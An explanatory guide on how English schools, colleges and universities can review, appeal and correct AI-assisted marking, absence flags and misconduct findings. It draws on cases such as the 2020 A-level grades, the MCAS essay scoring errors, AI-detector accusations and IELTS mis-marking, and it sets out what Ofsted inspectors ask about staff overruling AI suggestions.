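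| Tuesday 27 April | The exams officer gives Owen Price, another history teacher, a clean copy of the essay and two others whose marks the department has already agreed. He doesn't get Leila's mark, the AI's comments or her letter. |
| Thursday 29 April | He gives the essay 29. He then reads her letter and the original comments, and finds that they do leave out the comparison. |
| Friday 30 April | The head of history confirms the new mark. The exams officer corrects the school's records and replies to Leila. |

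Owen Price needs the two agreed essays because he might simply be more generous than his colleagues, and Leila's mark has to fit the standard that the school applied to everyone else. The reply could read:

> Your history coursework mark has gone up from 24 to 29 out of 40. An AI tool suggested 24, and your teacher saw that suggestion before deciding on the same mark. Mr Price, who had not marked your work before, read your essay without seeing either mark. He gave you credit for comparing the two historians on pages 5 to 8, which the original comments did not mention. We will send the new mark to the exam board, which may still adjust the whole school's marks. We are also checking whether the tool missed similar work in other students' essays. If you think we did not follow our review procedure, you can write to the head teacher by 7 May.

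Even if Mr Price had also given the essay 24, Leila would need to know who read it, what he looked at and why she got no more marks for the comparison.

### Where a complaint can go next

Most exam boards do not accept requests for a review of exam marking from students, so the school or college has to make them. If it refuses, the student can appeal the refusal, according to Ofqual's guidance for students, *What to do if you think there is a mistake* (2026). The board may raise or lower the mark, and it may charge a fee if the grade stays the same. The school can then appeal to the board and, for GCSEs, A-levels and a few other qualifications, ask Ofqual to review the case.

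| Decision | Who reconsiders it first | Outside body | What that body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam mark | The exam board | Ofqual, after an appeal to the board | Check whether the board followed the rules, but not re-mark the work |
| Vocational assessment marked by a college or training company | The provider, under its appeals procedure | The organisation that awards the qualification | Depends on its appeals policy |
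| Formal letter, risk flag or similar decision at a school or college | The provider, under its complaints procedure | Department for Education | Check how the provider handled the complaint |
| Refused school place | The independent appeal panel | The same panel | Require the school to admit the child |
| University misconduct finding | The university, under its appeals procedure | OIA | Recommend that the university reconsider, but not replace its academic judgement |
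| Use of personal data | The provider | ICO | Investigate and require changes |

Learners on vocational courses should check the awarding organisation's policy early. Open Awards' *Enquiries and Appeals Policy* (2026), for example, limits appeals where the provider marked the assessment.

A complaint can follow more than one of these routes. The catering student could ask the college to withdraw the letter that called her "disengaged", and complain separately that the college held inaccurate data about her. Since June 2026, providers have had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days. The ICO could look into the data, but it would not decide whether a formal letter was a good way to help her. Parents who think a school's tool discriminated against their disabled child can also take a claim to a tribunal.

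### The A-level grades of 2020

Appeal routes like these work for individual mistakes. In 2020, the problem for England's A-level students was the design of the whole grading system, which the appeals process was not built to address.

After the government cancelled exams, teachers gave each student the grade they thought most likely and ranked the students in each subject. *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* explains that Ofqual could not be sure schools had done this consistently and thought the grades were probably optimistic. Ofqual's statistical model therefore predicted a spread of grades for each subject at each school, based on the school's past results and the students' earlier exam results, and assigned those grades in rank order. Except in small classes, the teacher's proposed grade had no direct effect on a student's result.

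Students received the results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades and raised 2.26%, according to Tes' *A levels 2020*. Teachers had given 37.7% of entries an A or A*, and the model gave those grades to 27.6%. An outstanding student at a school with a history of weak results could do particularly badly. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* later examined students whose calculated grades were three or more grades below their teachers' grades across their A-levels.

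Only schools and colleges could appeal, and only if the exam board had not followed its procedures properly or had used incorrect data, as *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* sets out. They could not appeal on the ground that the model had misjudged a student, even if a teacher had examples of the student's excellent work. Ministers had promised an appeal based on mock exam results, but Ofqual published the rules for it on 15 August and withdrew them the same day.

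On 17 August the government dropped the model's grades. Each student's final grade was the teacher's or the model's, whichever was higher, according to FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). By then universities had turned students away because of the lower grades, and some courses were full.

The reversal doesn't show that 39.1% of the grades were wrong. Some teachers had probably been too generous, and because nobody sat the exams, there is no way to find out which. The model was also a statistical formula, not what most people now call AI. But a college that lets software replace tutors' judgements and accepts appeals only about wrong data would leave its learners in the same position.

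### The Massachusetts essays of 2025

Massachusetts uses computers to score the essays in its state tests, the MCAS. For pupils aged roughly 8 to 14, a computer gives the first score and trained people check 10% of the essays, according to the state education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. Older pupils' essays each get one score from a computer and one from a person.

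In mid-July 2025 a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some MCAS scores did not match her pupils' essays. The district's assistant superintendent re-read three of the essays. One score was out by one point and another by two, and she gave six out of seven to the third essay, which had scored zero. The state then had its testing contractor, Cognia, investigate and rescore the affected essays, and the problem was resolved in early August. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores, across 145 districts, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The article puts this at one or two pupils per district, but its totals average nearly ten.

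The routine 10% check had not alerted the state to the fault. If the wrong scores were spread evenly, the check should have included about 140 of them, so the small sample does not fully explain why. The people checking may have treated each mismatch as an ordinary disagreement between two markers, or the fault may have changed the scores after the check. The state's public explanation, a "technical issue", does not show whether either of these happened.

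Sending schools preliminary results worked because they had time to report problems before the state finalised the scores. The teacher knew her pupils and could compare the scores with their essays. An English academy trust could do the same by giving teachers a week to check the tool's mock exam marks before anyone uses them to choose sets.

### What universities treated as proof of cheating

A detector's score is an estimate, and even a low error rate can lead to many false accusations when thousands of essays are checked. Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, 500 of them written by AI. A detector that catches 80% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 495 essays. Students wrote 95 of those themselves, or nearly one in five.

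In July 2025 the OIA published *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a set of summaries of complaints about such cases. In one, a university called an international student to a *viva*, an oral examination about the work, after the detector Turnitin flagged the student's coursework. The staff treated a poor performance in the viva as proof of misconduct and gave the work zero. They had not shared their evidence beforehand or asked how the student had written the work, and they held the viva long after it was submitted. The university rejected the student's appeal because "the grounds had not been met", without showing that it had considered what the student said. The OIA upheld the complaint.

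At another university, a student said in a viva that they used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The misconduct panel wrongly recorded this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA also found that the panel had not considered whether the detector might be less reliable for people writing in a second language. It upheld only part of the complaint, because the university had reasonable evidence that someone else had given the student too much help.

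In a third case, the panel considered the detector's result and also compared an autistic student's essay with their earlier work. But it did not show the student all the essays it was using or properly consider the student's plans and notes. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. Made-up references are stronger evidence, but a university that relied heavily on them also agreed to reconsider. According to the OIA, the student had supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts, and the university had not explained why these did not persuade it.

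The OIA is equally cautious when students use detectors against staff. An MBA student complained that a detector had flagged dissertation feedback as partly AI-written. The university gave more weight to the marker's account, and the OIA thought that was reasonable.

The OIA chose which cases to publish, so these few can't show how often universities make mistakes. Figures from the Australian Catholic University give some idea of the possible scale. It recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The university called the figures "substantially overstated" but said that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. It also said that it immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's detector,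 but documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC indicated that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. One paramedic student who asked for more evidence received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

A nursing student at ACU waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her missing out on a graduate job. ACU switched off Turnitin's AI detector from 17 March 2025 (*Turnitin AI Indicator tool*, 2025).

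### Putting an error right

Changing the complainant's result is only part of the work. Suppose a rejected applicant appeals in September to a college that uses software to rank applicants, and staff discover that the tool counted her overseas maths certificate as a fail. The college should then:

1. **Stop the use.** The admissions manager pauses the ranking that day, and staff read any remaining applications themselves.
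2. **Find everyone affected.** A search for overseas certificates finds 11 more rejected applicants. The log of AI suggestions and corrections shows which version of the tool ranked each of them.
3. **Correct every record.** This includes the college's own files and any copies it sent to other organisations.
4. **Tell the people affected.** Each applicant gets a letter that explains the error, apologises and says what will happen next.
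5. **Repair the consequences.** Staff read all 12 applications and decide that four of these people should have had a place.
6. **Change the check that failed.** Staff now read a sample of rejected applications before any letters go out, including some with overseas certificates.

Repairing the consequences is usually the hardest step. The applicants' course is now full, so the college could add four places or let them start late. If neither is possible, it could guarantee them places next year and help with any costs of waiting. For a student wrongly found to have cheated, the university should remove the finding and any cap on her marks, and have someone mark the essay that received zero. It should also write to any placement or employer it had told about the case.

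Correcting an error can mean finding tens of thousands of people. Cambridge English uses fixed answer keys, not AI, to automatically mark the listening and reading papers in IELTS, an English test that many people take for visas and university places. A fault in this marking went unnoticed from August 2023 to September 2025. Ofqual's *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026) reports that 93,865 tests had wrong marks and 62,794 people needed a corrected result. Cambridge English emailed them individually in November and December 2025, offered each a refund or a free resit, and helped organisations that had relied on the wrong results. It spent more than £6 million on correcting the error and its effects, and Ofqual fined it £875,000.

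Ofqual blamed inadequate testing and monitoring of changes to the marking system. The fault was discovered only after Cambridge English improved its error monitoring, so a provider can't rely on complaints to reveal this kind of mistake.

### Who should get a correction

If only people who complain get a correction, those with time, money and confidence will tend to benefit. In Texas, where computers score most of the written answers in state tests, school districts can ask for a person to rescore written answers. Districts requested this for 64,489 reading tests in spring 2026, and more than 13,300 scores went up, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). A district pays $50 for each test whose score stays the same. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests and 34% of the scores rose, so the rest would have cost it about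 $168,000.

More than 250 of the state's 1,200 or so districts and charter school networks requested rescoring. Some of the others had reasonable grounds not to, and one had looked at several students' scores and decided that it would gain nothing. But a student's chance of a correction depended partly on whether adults in her district had the time to read her essay and the money to risk a fee. At one Dallas high school in 2025, rescoring moved seven students from a fail to a pass in English, which spared some of them a remedial class, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

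Districts picked the essays they thought deserved higher scores, so the Texas figures don't mean that one in five of all scores was too low. Human scorers had given 42% of the scores that later rose, so the computer was not the only source of error.

Texas argues that scoring every essay by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. But it can correct many students' scores without waiting for requests. It rescored essays for free if one more point would have moved the student up a level. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that a separate review of short typed answers, which the state's scoring engine had not marked, gave extra credit to about 27,200 students. The state gave "ferst" for "first" as an example of an answer that might earn credit.

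A provider can decide how widely to check for similar errors by asking what caused the first one. If one teacher misread one essay, it is reasonable to correct the error when the student asks. If the cause could have affected other students, as when a tool ignores comparisons between historians, the provider should look for those students even if they haven't complained. When an appeal reveals a failure in an exam board's assessment process, Ofqual requires the board to take all reasonable steps to identify other affected learners and correct or reduce the harm.

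Agreeing on what to do is harder when learners' results were too high. Texas never lowers a score on review. FE Week reported that the exam board OCR let three students keep a grade they had gained by mistake, to avoid harming them. Cambridge English at first planned to correct every IELTS result that was too low but only some of those that were too high. Ofqual replied that the default is to correct all of them, and Cambridge English did so, lowering the overall results of 1,115 tests.

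When a result is too high, the case for leaving it alone is that the learner did nothing wrong and may have made plans that depend on it. The case for lowering it is strongest when other people rely on it. A hospital hiring a nurse needs to know how good her English is, and if two applicants compete for one university place, a mark that is too high for one is unfair to the other.

It usually makes sense for a school or college to correct any record that someone will use again, but leave alone what the learner has already built on it. A college that admitted someone through a ranking error should not remove her from the course in November. If a mock exam mark was five points too high, the school should correct it before anyone uses it to predict a grade, explain the change to the pupil and her parents, and let her stay in the higher set if she is coping. She may also need extra teaching that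 she wasn't offered because the wrong mark suggested she was doing well.

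## What inspectors ask and what evidence answers them

Ofsted does not grade the use of AI or make it an explicit part of its inspection framework, so inspectors may not ask about it at all. *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2026), for use from 7 September, focuses on "the quality of decision-making about AI". Leaders therefore need to be able to explain why they chose a tool, how they know when it is wrong and what it has done for learners.

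### How AI comes up in an inspection

Ofsted's *School inspection operating guide for inspectors* (2026) tells inspectors that they need not ask whether a school uses AI or search for it. Inspectors who find a school using AI anyway should note four things:

- the way leaders decided to put it into use
- what difference it has made, for instance to absence
- how the school keeps track of it
- what the school does to check that the AI is safe, gives accurate results and serves pupils' interests

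Inspectors with concerns about a school's use of AI should contact the duty desk, which advises them during inspections. Ofsted's *Further education and skills operating guide for inspectors* (2026) contains the same instruction, with "learners and apprentices" instead of "pupils".

This wording dates from 12 June 2026. Ofsted's page *Inspecting further education and skills guide for providers* (2025) shows that Ofsted updated its further education guidance again on 28 August. *Ofsted Inclusion CPD 2026* (2026), a Tes training pack, gives the same date for the school guide. Leaders should check the current version before quoting either guide.

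Neither passage mentions overruling. The fourth item comes closest, because checking a tool's results makes them more accurate only if staff can change the wrong ones. Inspectors therefore have reason to ask about overruling, even if they don't use the word, and a provider can answer by showing how staff correct AI suggestions.

AI is most likely to come up while inspectors are looking at something else. By 8am on the first day, a school must give them an up-to-date analysis of attendance, a list of referrals to the safeguarding lead and the minutes of governors' or trustees' meetings. Inspectors will come across AI if it wrote the analysis or raised one of the referrals. A complaint can also lead them to it. They cannot investigate the complaint or base a grade on it, but they can consider the wider issues it raises when they plan the inspection. A mother's complaint about a letter that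 called her daughter "disengaged" might prompt them to look at how the school handles absence.

Inspectors are less likely to ask about marking, because Ofsted does not use pupils' work to evaluate teachers' marking. A school therefore can't rely on an inspection to reveal that its AI tool marks too harshly.

In its statement on AI, Ofsted says inspectors can judge whether a provider manages AI sensibly without understanding how it is programmed, just as they can with a firewall. They may ask whether leaders considered the risks to data protection, safeguarding and fairness before introducing a tool, and how leaders would notice new risks. Their reports mention AI only if it is crucial to a wider decision. In settings that Ofsted also regulates, inspectors' findings about the impact of AI can inform enforcement action.

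### Questions about the causes of absence

One of the statement's two examples is a school that uses AI to identify causes of absence. Inspectors may consider how the tool fits into the school's approach to absence. They could ask the following questions at a hypothetical school where the tool suggests a likely reason for each frequently absent pupil's absences.

| Inspector's question | Weak answer | Good answer |
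|---|---|---|
| How do you know why these pupils are absent? | The system tells us, and it's very accurate. | The tool suggests a reason, and our attendance officer rings the family before she records it. She rang 60 families this term, and the reason was wrong for 14. |
| What did you do about those 14? | Staff can always override it. | It had nine of them down as disengaged, but their bus now left before the end of school. We corrected the records and asked the council to move the bus. |
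| Is it wrong more often for some pupils? | The supplier tests for bias. | Three of the other five were young carers. That's too few to be sure, but a head of year now rings those families herself. |
| Has attendance improved? | It saves the office five hours a week. | The nine have gone from 78% to 91% since the bus changed. Attendance hasn't moved for the rest, so we're reviewing whether to keep the tool. |

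The weak answers could all be true, but they are about the software or the rules, so the inspector learns nothing about the pupils. The good answers include two unflattering facts, that the tool was wrong for nearly a quarter of the families and that most pupils' attendance has not improved. They still make a better case for the leaders, because the leaders could only have found out about the bus by checking the tool's suggestions.

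### Questions about child protection summaries

Ofsted's other example is a local authority that uses AI to summarise child protection conferences, the meetings where professionals and the family discuss whether a child needs a protection plan. Inspectors may want to know how the authority makes sure the summaries are accurate.

An inspector could pick a recent conference and ask who checked the summary, and against what. "The chair signs off every summary" is a weak answer, because a chair can read a clear, well-written summary without noticing what it leaves out. A manager with a better check might answer:

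> The chair compares each draft with her own notes on the same day. In May we also asked the minute-takers at 20 conferences to write down the main risks and decisions before they saw the draft. Three drafts had left out something important. One left out the grandmother's statement that the father had moved back in. The chairs had spotted two of the three omissions. Chairs now read the list of risks aloud before the meeting ends and check the draft against it.

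Three errors are too few to give a reliable catch rate, and the manager doesn't claim one. But the authority looked for omissions, found one that its usual check had missed and changed the check. The inspector should next ask about the child whose summary was wrong. The authority needs to have corrected that summary and told everyone who received it.

Schools also receive these summaries, because their safeguarding leads often attend the conferences. A safeguarding lead should check the summary's account of what she told the meeting and ask for a correction if it is wrong, since a social worker may rely on it months later.

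### Evidence that exists anyway

Ofsted tells school inspectors to "avoid auditing paperwork" and to evaluate what leaders have learned from their own analysis and what they have done as a result. Schools do not have to write evidence for each standard, prepare a presentation or complete a formal self-evaluation. They also do not have to provide predictions of pupils' attainment or pupil-tracking information.

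Staff still need a register of AI uses, a log of decisions and the results of blind re-checks for their own work. When a tutor is ill, the stand-in looks in the log to see which flags the tutor has dealt with. The head of English uses the re-check results to decide whether to keep the marking tool. A simple test for any document is whether the provider would keep it if Ofsted never came. A folder of log screenshots labelled "AI evidence for inspection" fails that test because staff can already open the log.

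Leaders have little time to produce such a folder anyway, because the lead inspector usually rings on a Monday morning and the inspection can start the next day. They could write an AI policy that afternoon, but not a genuine record of a term's checks.

Colleges should be a little more careful. Ofsted does not expect them to write evidence for each standard either, but the guide for college inspectors leaves out the line about auditing paperwork and tells inspectors to review documents to connect their evidence. The law also allows inspectors to look at a college's computers and copy its records.

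Early experience of the new inspections suggests that leaders' knowledge matters more than their files. In *What we learned from four Ofsted report card inspections*, Andrew Rigby, national director of education at the academy trust REAch2, writes that good organisation helped the trust's schools, but leaders' ability to explain their next steps and "point to live evidence with confidence" mattered more. He was writing about inspection in general, not AI, and about only one trust.

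As well as leaders, inspectors meet a group of staff chosen at random on the first day of a school inspection, mainly to discuss safeguarding. They also meet any early-career teachers, who may be best placed to say whether new staff feel able to disagree with the software. Inspectors ask governors how they know that staff understand and follow the school's policies, and they ask trust leaders how they know that systems work as intended.

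A governor who has read only the AI policy will struggle to answer that question. A better-informed one could say: "In November, staff were catching about one in five of the AI's wrong marks. We asked what would change, and teachers now mark the essays before they see its marks. We'll get the new figure in March."

### Following one overruled suggestion

An inspector can test a provider's checks on AI suggestions in about ten minutes by asking a member of staff for the last suggestion they overruled and following what happened to it. Ofsted's guides do not prescribe this test, but it suits inspectors who would rather see how a provider works than read about it.

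At the catering student's college, an inspector who visits in December 2026 might ask Martin Pike, her tutor. He remembers a flag he cleared on 23 November because he could explain the student's absences. The inspector could then check five things:

1. **The log.** It shows the original flag, his decision and his reason.
2. **The letters.** None went to her home.
3. **The attendance office.** Nobody there has booked the formal meeting.
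4. **The next Monday's list.** The tool has not flagged her again on the same figures.
5. **The phone call.** He rang her that Friday, as he had planned, and noted what they agreed.

If the letter went out anyway, the inspector has learned more than they could have from the college's AI policy. They can do all this from the college's records, without needing to question the student about her mother's illness.

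Some staff will say they have never overruled a suggestion. That may be reasonable for a tutor who has had only five flags. If one flag in ten is wrong, there is a 59% chance that all five were right. But if a teacher has reviewed 50 marks from a tool with the same error rate, the chance that all 50 were right is only about one in 200. The inspector should ask her what she looked at before she accepted the last one.

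Staff examples can also mislead inspectors, because staff naturally choose ones that reflect well on them. In the academy trust whose teachers missed most of the tool's errors, any mark they had rightly corrected would still have impressed an inspector. It helps if the inspector also picks an accepted suggestion from the log and asks how the teacher checked it, then asks leaders about a wrong suggestion that nobody caught in time. Leaders who have measured how well their checks work will have an example ready.

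A principal can ask staff the inspectors' questions at any time. Rehearsing the answers would defeat the purpose, because the principal, like the inspectors, needs to know what staff really do.

### What each kind of evidence proves

The list below ranks evidence from weakest to strongest by how well it shows whether staff correct wrong AI suggestions, but Ofsted itself does not rank evidence about AI.

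| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Leaders have said that staff decide | Whether staff know this or can do it |
| Register of AI uses | Someone has named a decision-maker for each use | Whether that person has the time and looks |
| Training records | Staff attended, and perhaps passed a test | Whether they check suggestions on a busy day |
| Log of decisions | Staff sometimes disagree, and give reasons | Whether they were right, and what they missed |
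| Suggestions traced to the end | A correction reached the letter, the records and the parents' app | Whether staff notice most errors |
| Measured catch rate | Staff caught a known share of the errors tested | Whether leaders did anything about the rest |
| A change to the check, and a second measurement | Leaders found a weakness, acted on it and tested the result | Whether it will last, and whether learners benefit |

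The lower kinds of evidence still matter, as Baltimore County's school district found when it could not prove that it had trained its principals. But on their own, a policy and training records show only what a provider intended to happen.

The order also holds only if each piece of evidence is well made. Catching all of five obvious seeded errors is weaker evidence than a log in which tutors regularly give specific, sensible reasons. A change is weak evidence if nobody measured the problem first, because leaders may have fixed the wrong thing.

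Small providers will seldom have the evidence listed at the bottom of the table. The manager of a small training company can still trace three AI suggestions from start to finish and explain why the company doesn't use AI for anything more serious. An inspector who asks about the quality of decisions should accept limiting AI use in this way as a good decision.

### What other bodies can demand in writing

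Other regulators do not have to share Ofsted's dislike of paperwork, so a college that can satisfy an Ofsted inspector in conversation may still need to show them documents.

| Body | Who answers to it | What it can ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | Organisations that decide how to use personal data, including schools and colleges | Records of how they use the data, risk assessments, and evidence of the part people took in decisions |
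| Ofqual | Exam boards and other awarding organisations | A yearly statement on whether they follow its rules, prompt notice of serious problems, and other information on request |
| EU market surveillance authorities | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI in the EU, once those duties apply in December 2027 | The supplier's technical documents, including its measures for human oversight, and logs |
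| Estyn | Providers in Wales | The provider's evaluation of its own work and its plans for improvement |

For most English providers, the ICO is the regulator to prepare for. Data protection law requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so a college that can't produce any records is already in difficulty. It could not excuse a missing log by saying that an Ofsted inspector had not wanted to see it. The ICO can issue a formal notice requiring information and can carry out a compulsory audit.

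Ofqual's demands can reach schools through the awarding organisations, even though Ofqual does not inspect schools' marking. If an awarding organisation has to explain to Ofqual how a batch of coursework got the wrong marks, it will ask the school how teachers arrived at them. A teacher who used an AI tool will then need to show that she read the work and decided the mark herself.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the EU AI Act's rules on products. Suppliers hold much of what these authorities can ask for, but organisations that use high-risk tools must cooperate too. Public bodies must also tell the authority what their assessment of a tool's effects on fundamental rights found. An English school outside the Act could still ask its supplier for the documents on human oversight, since a company that sells in the EU will have to write them.

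Estyn starts from the provider's self-evaluation, which Ofsted does not require. Neither that evaluation nor the improvement plan has to include a section on AI. But if a Welsh college relies on AI to identify learners at risk, it would be odd for its self-evaluation to leave out how well the tool worked.

The same records can serve all these purposes. The log entry for the catering student's flag would help the college answer the ICO and give her tutor a specific example to discuss with an inspector.

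### What Ofsted has reported so far

Inspectors leave AI out of their reports unless it is crucial, so the reports are a poor guide to how much AI inspectors come across. A report that doesn't mention AI may describe a school that uses none, or one where inspectors recorded the school's checks but saw no reason to report them.

Ofsted's press release on its annual report of 3 December 2026 also did not mention AI. The report draws on thousands of inspections and visits, and the three challenges in the press release are regional inequality, disengagement from education, and illegal and unsafe provision. The full report may still discuss AI, since a press release covers only the main findings. But the report covers the year to 31 August 2026, which ended a week before inspectors started using the September guides, so any evidence from the new instruction will come later.

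Until then, Ofsted's 2025 study of early adopters is a better source than its inspection reports on how providers manage AI.

### The case for and against an inspection standard

Ofsted says its present approach to AI is not final. It could add a specific standard to the toolkit inspectors use for grading, for example that staff can correct AI suggestions and that leaders know how often they catch errors.

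One reason to add it is that AI is now a normal part of teachers' work. FE News' *Teacher confidence in AI grows, but call for more training* (2026) reports that only 12% of schoolteachers surveyed by the education company Pearson said they did not use AI in their jobs, down from 20% a year earlier. Pearson sells digital products to schools and has an interest in these figures, but an earlier government survey also found that many teachers used AI. Leaving inspectors to come across such common use by chance is hard to defend. They are least likely to notice the tools that staff accept without question, because nobody talks about those.

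A standard would also help leaders know what inspectors expect of them. "Sensible decisions" could mean a monthly approval committee to one inspector and a good conversation with the head to another. Ofsted put the core of the expectation into one sentence in a 2024 paper, which it later withdrew. No independent body yet checks whether products meet the Department for Education's safety standards, so inspection is one of the few ways for anyone outside a school to look at how staff use those products.

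Ofsted's own objection to a standard is that it lacks the evidence to define good use of AI. Supporters can reply that letting staff correct a wrong mark is a minimum, and doesn't require Ofsted to define good use. That reply works for the power to overrule but is less convincing for catch rates, because researchers have hardly measured them in real classrooms and nobody knows what rate a good school should achieve. Ofsted would be tempted to ask for things that inspectors can easily see, such as a policy or a trained AI lead, but these are the weakest evidence. A target for the override rate would be worse, because teachers could meet it by changing marks that were right.

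A badly chosen standard could lower a school's grade, because a school must meet every expected standard in an area to get the "expected standard" grade, although minor inconsistencies do not count against it. If Ofsted added an AI standard to leadership and governance, missing it could lower a school's grade for that area to "needs attention", which usually leads to monitoring. In 2025/26, at least 85% of early years providers, schools and further education providers reached at least the expected standard for leadership and governance. Rigby reports that schools have already missed the higher "strong" grade because of a single descriptor.

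Another standard would also add to workload. In October 2026 Ofsted published research by IFF Research, in which four in ten providers said that inspection had harmed their own or their staff's mental wellbeing "a fair amount" or "a lot". The workload was manageable for 55% of them and not for 27%, so one more standard might be bearable. But many schools would probably respond to it by writing the documents that Ofsted tells them not to write.

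Inspections are also too rare to keep up with changes in the software. Ofsted inspects most schools about once every four years. A supplier can change its model several times in that period, and a check that worked in 2026 may not work in 2028. A standard would push leaders to prepare, but providers would still need to take their own regular measurements.

A prompt would be a better first step than a graded standard. The toolkit already includes prompts for gathering evidence alongside the standards, and Ofsted could add a question such as "How do leaders know that staff notice when AI is wrong?" Every school would see the question, but no school would lose a grade over one missing document.

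Ofsted could use the answers to build the evidence it says it lacks. The notes inspectors have made since September are a start, but they cover only providers where AI happened to come up. Asking the same question at 200 randomly chosen inspections would show what share of providers had ever tested their checks, to within about seven percentage points. Ofsted may already carry out research during college inspections without affecting the result, so it could start there before deciding whether to grade providers on this.
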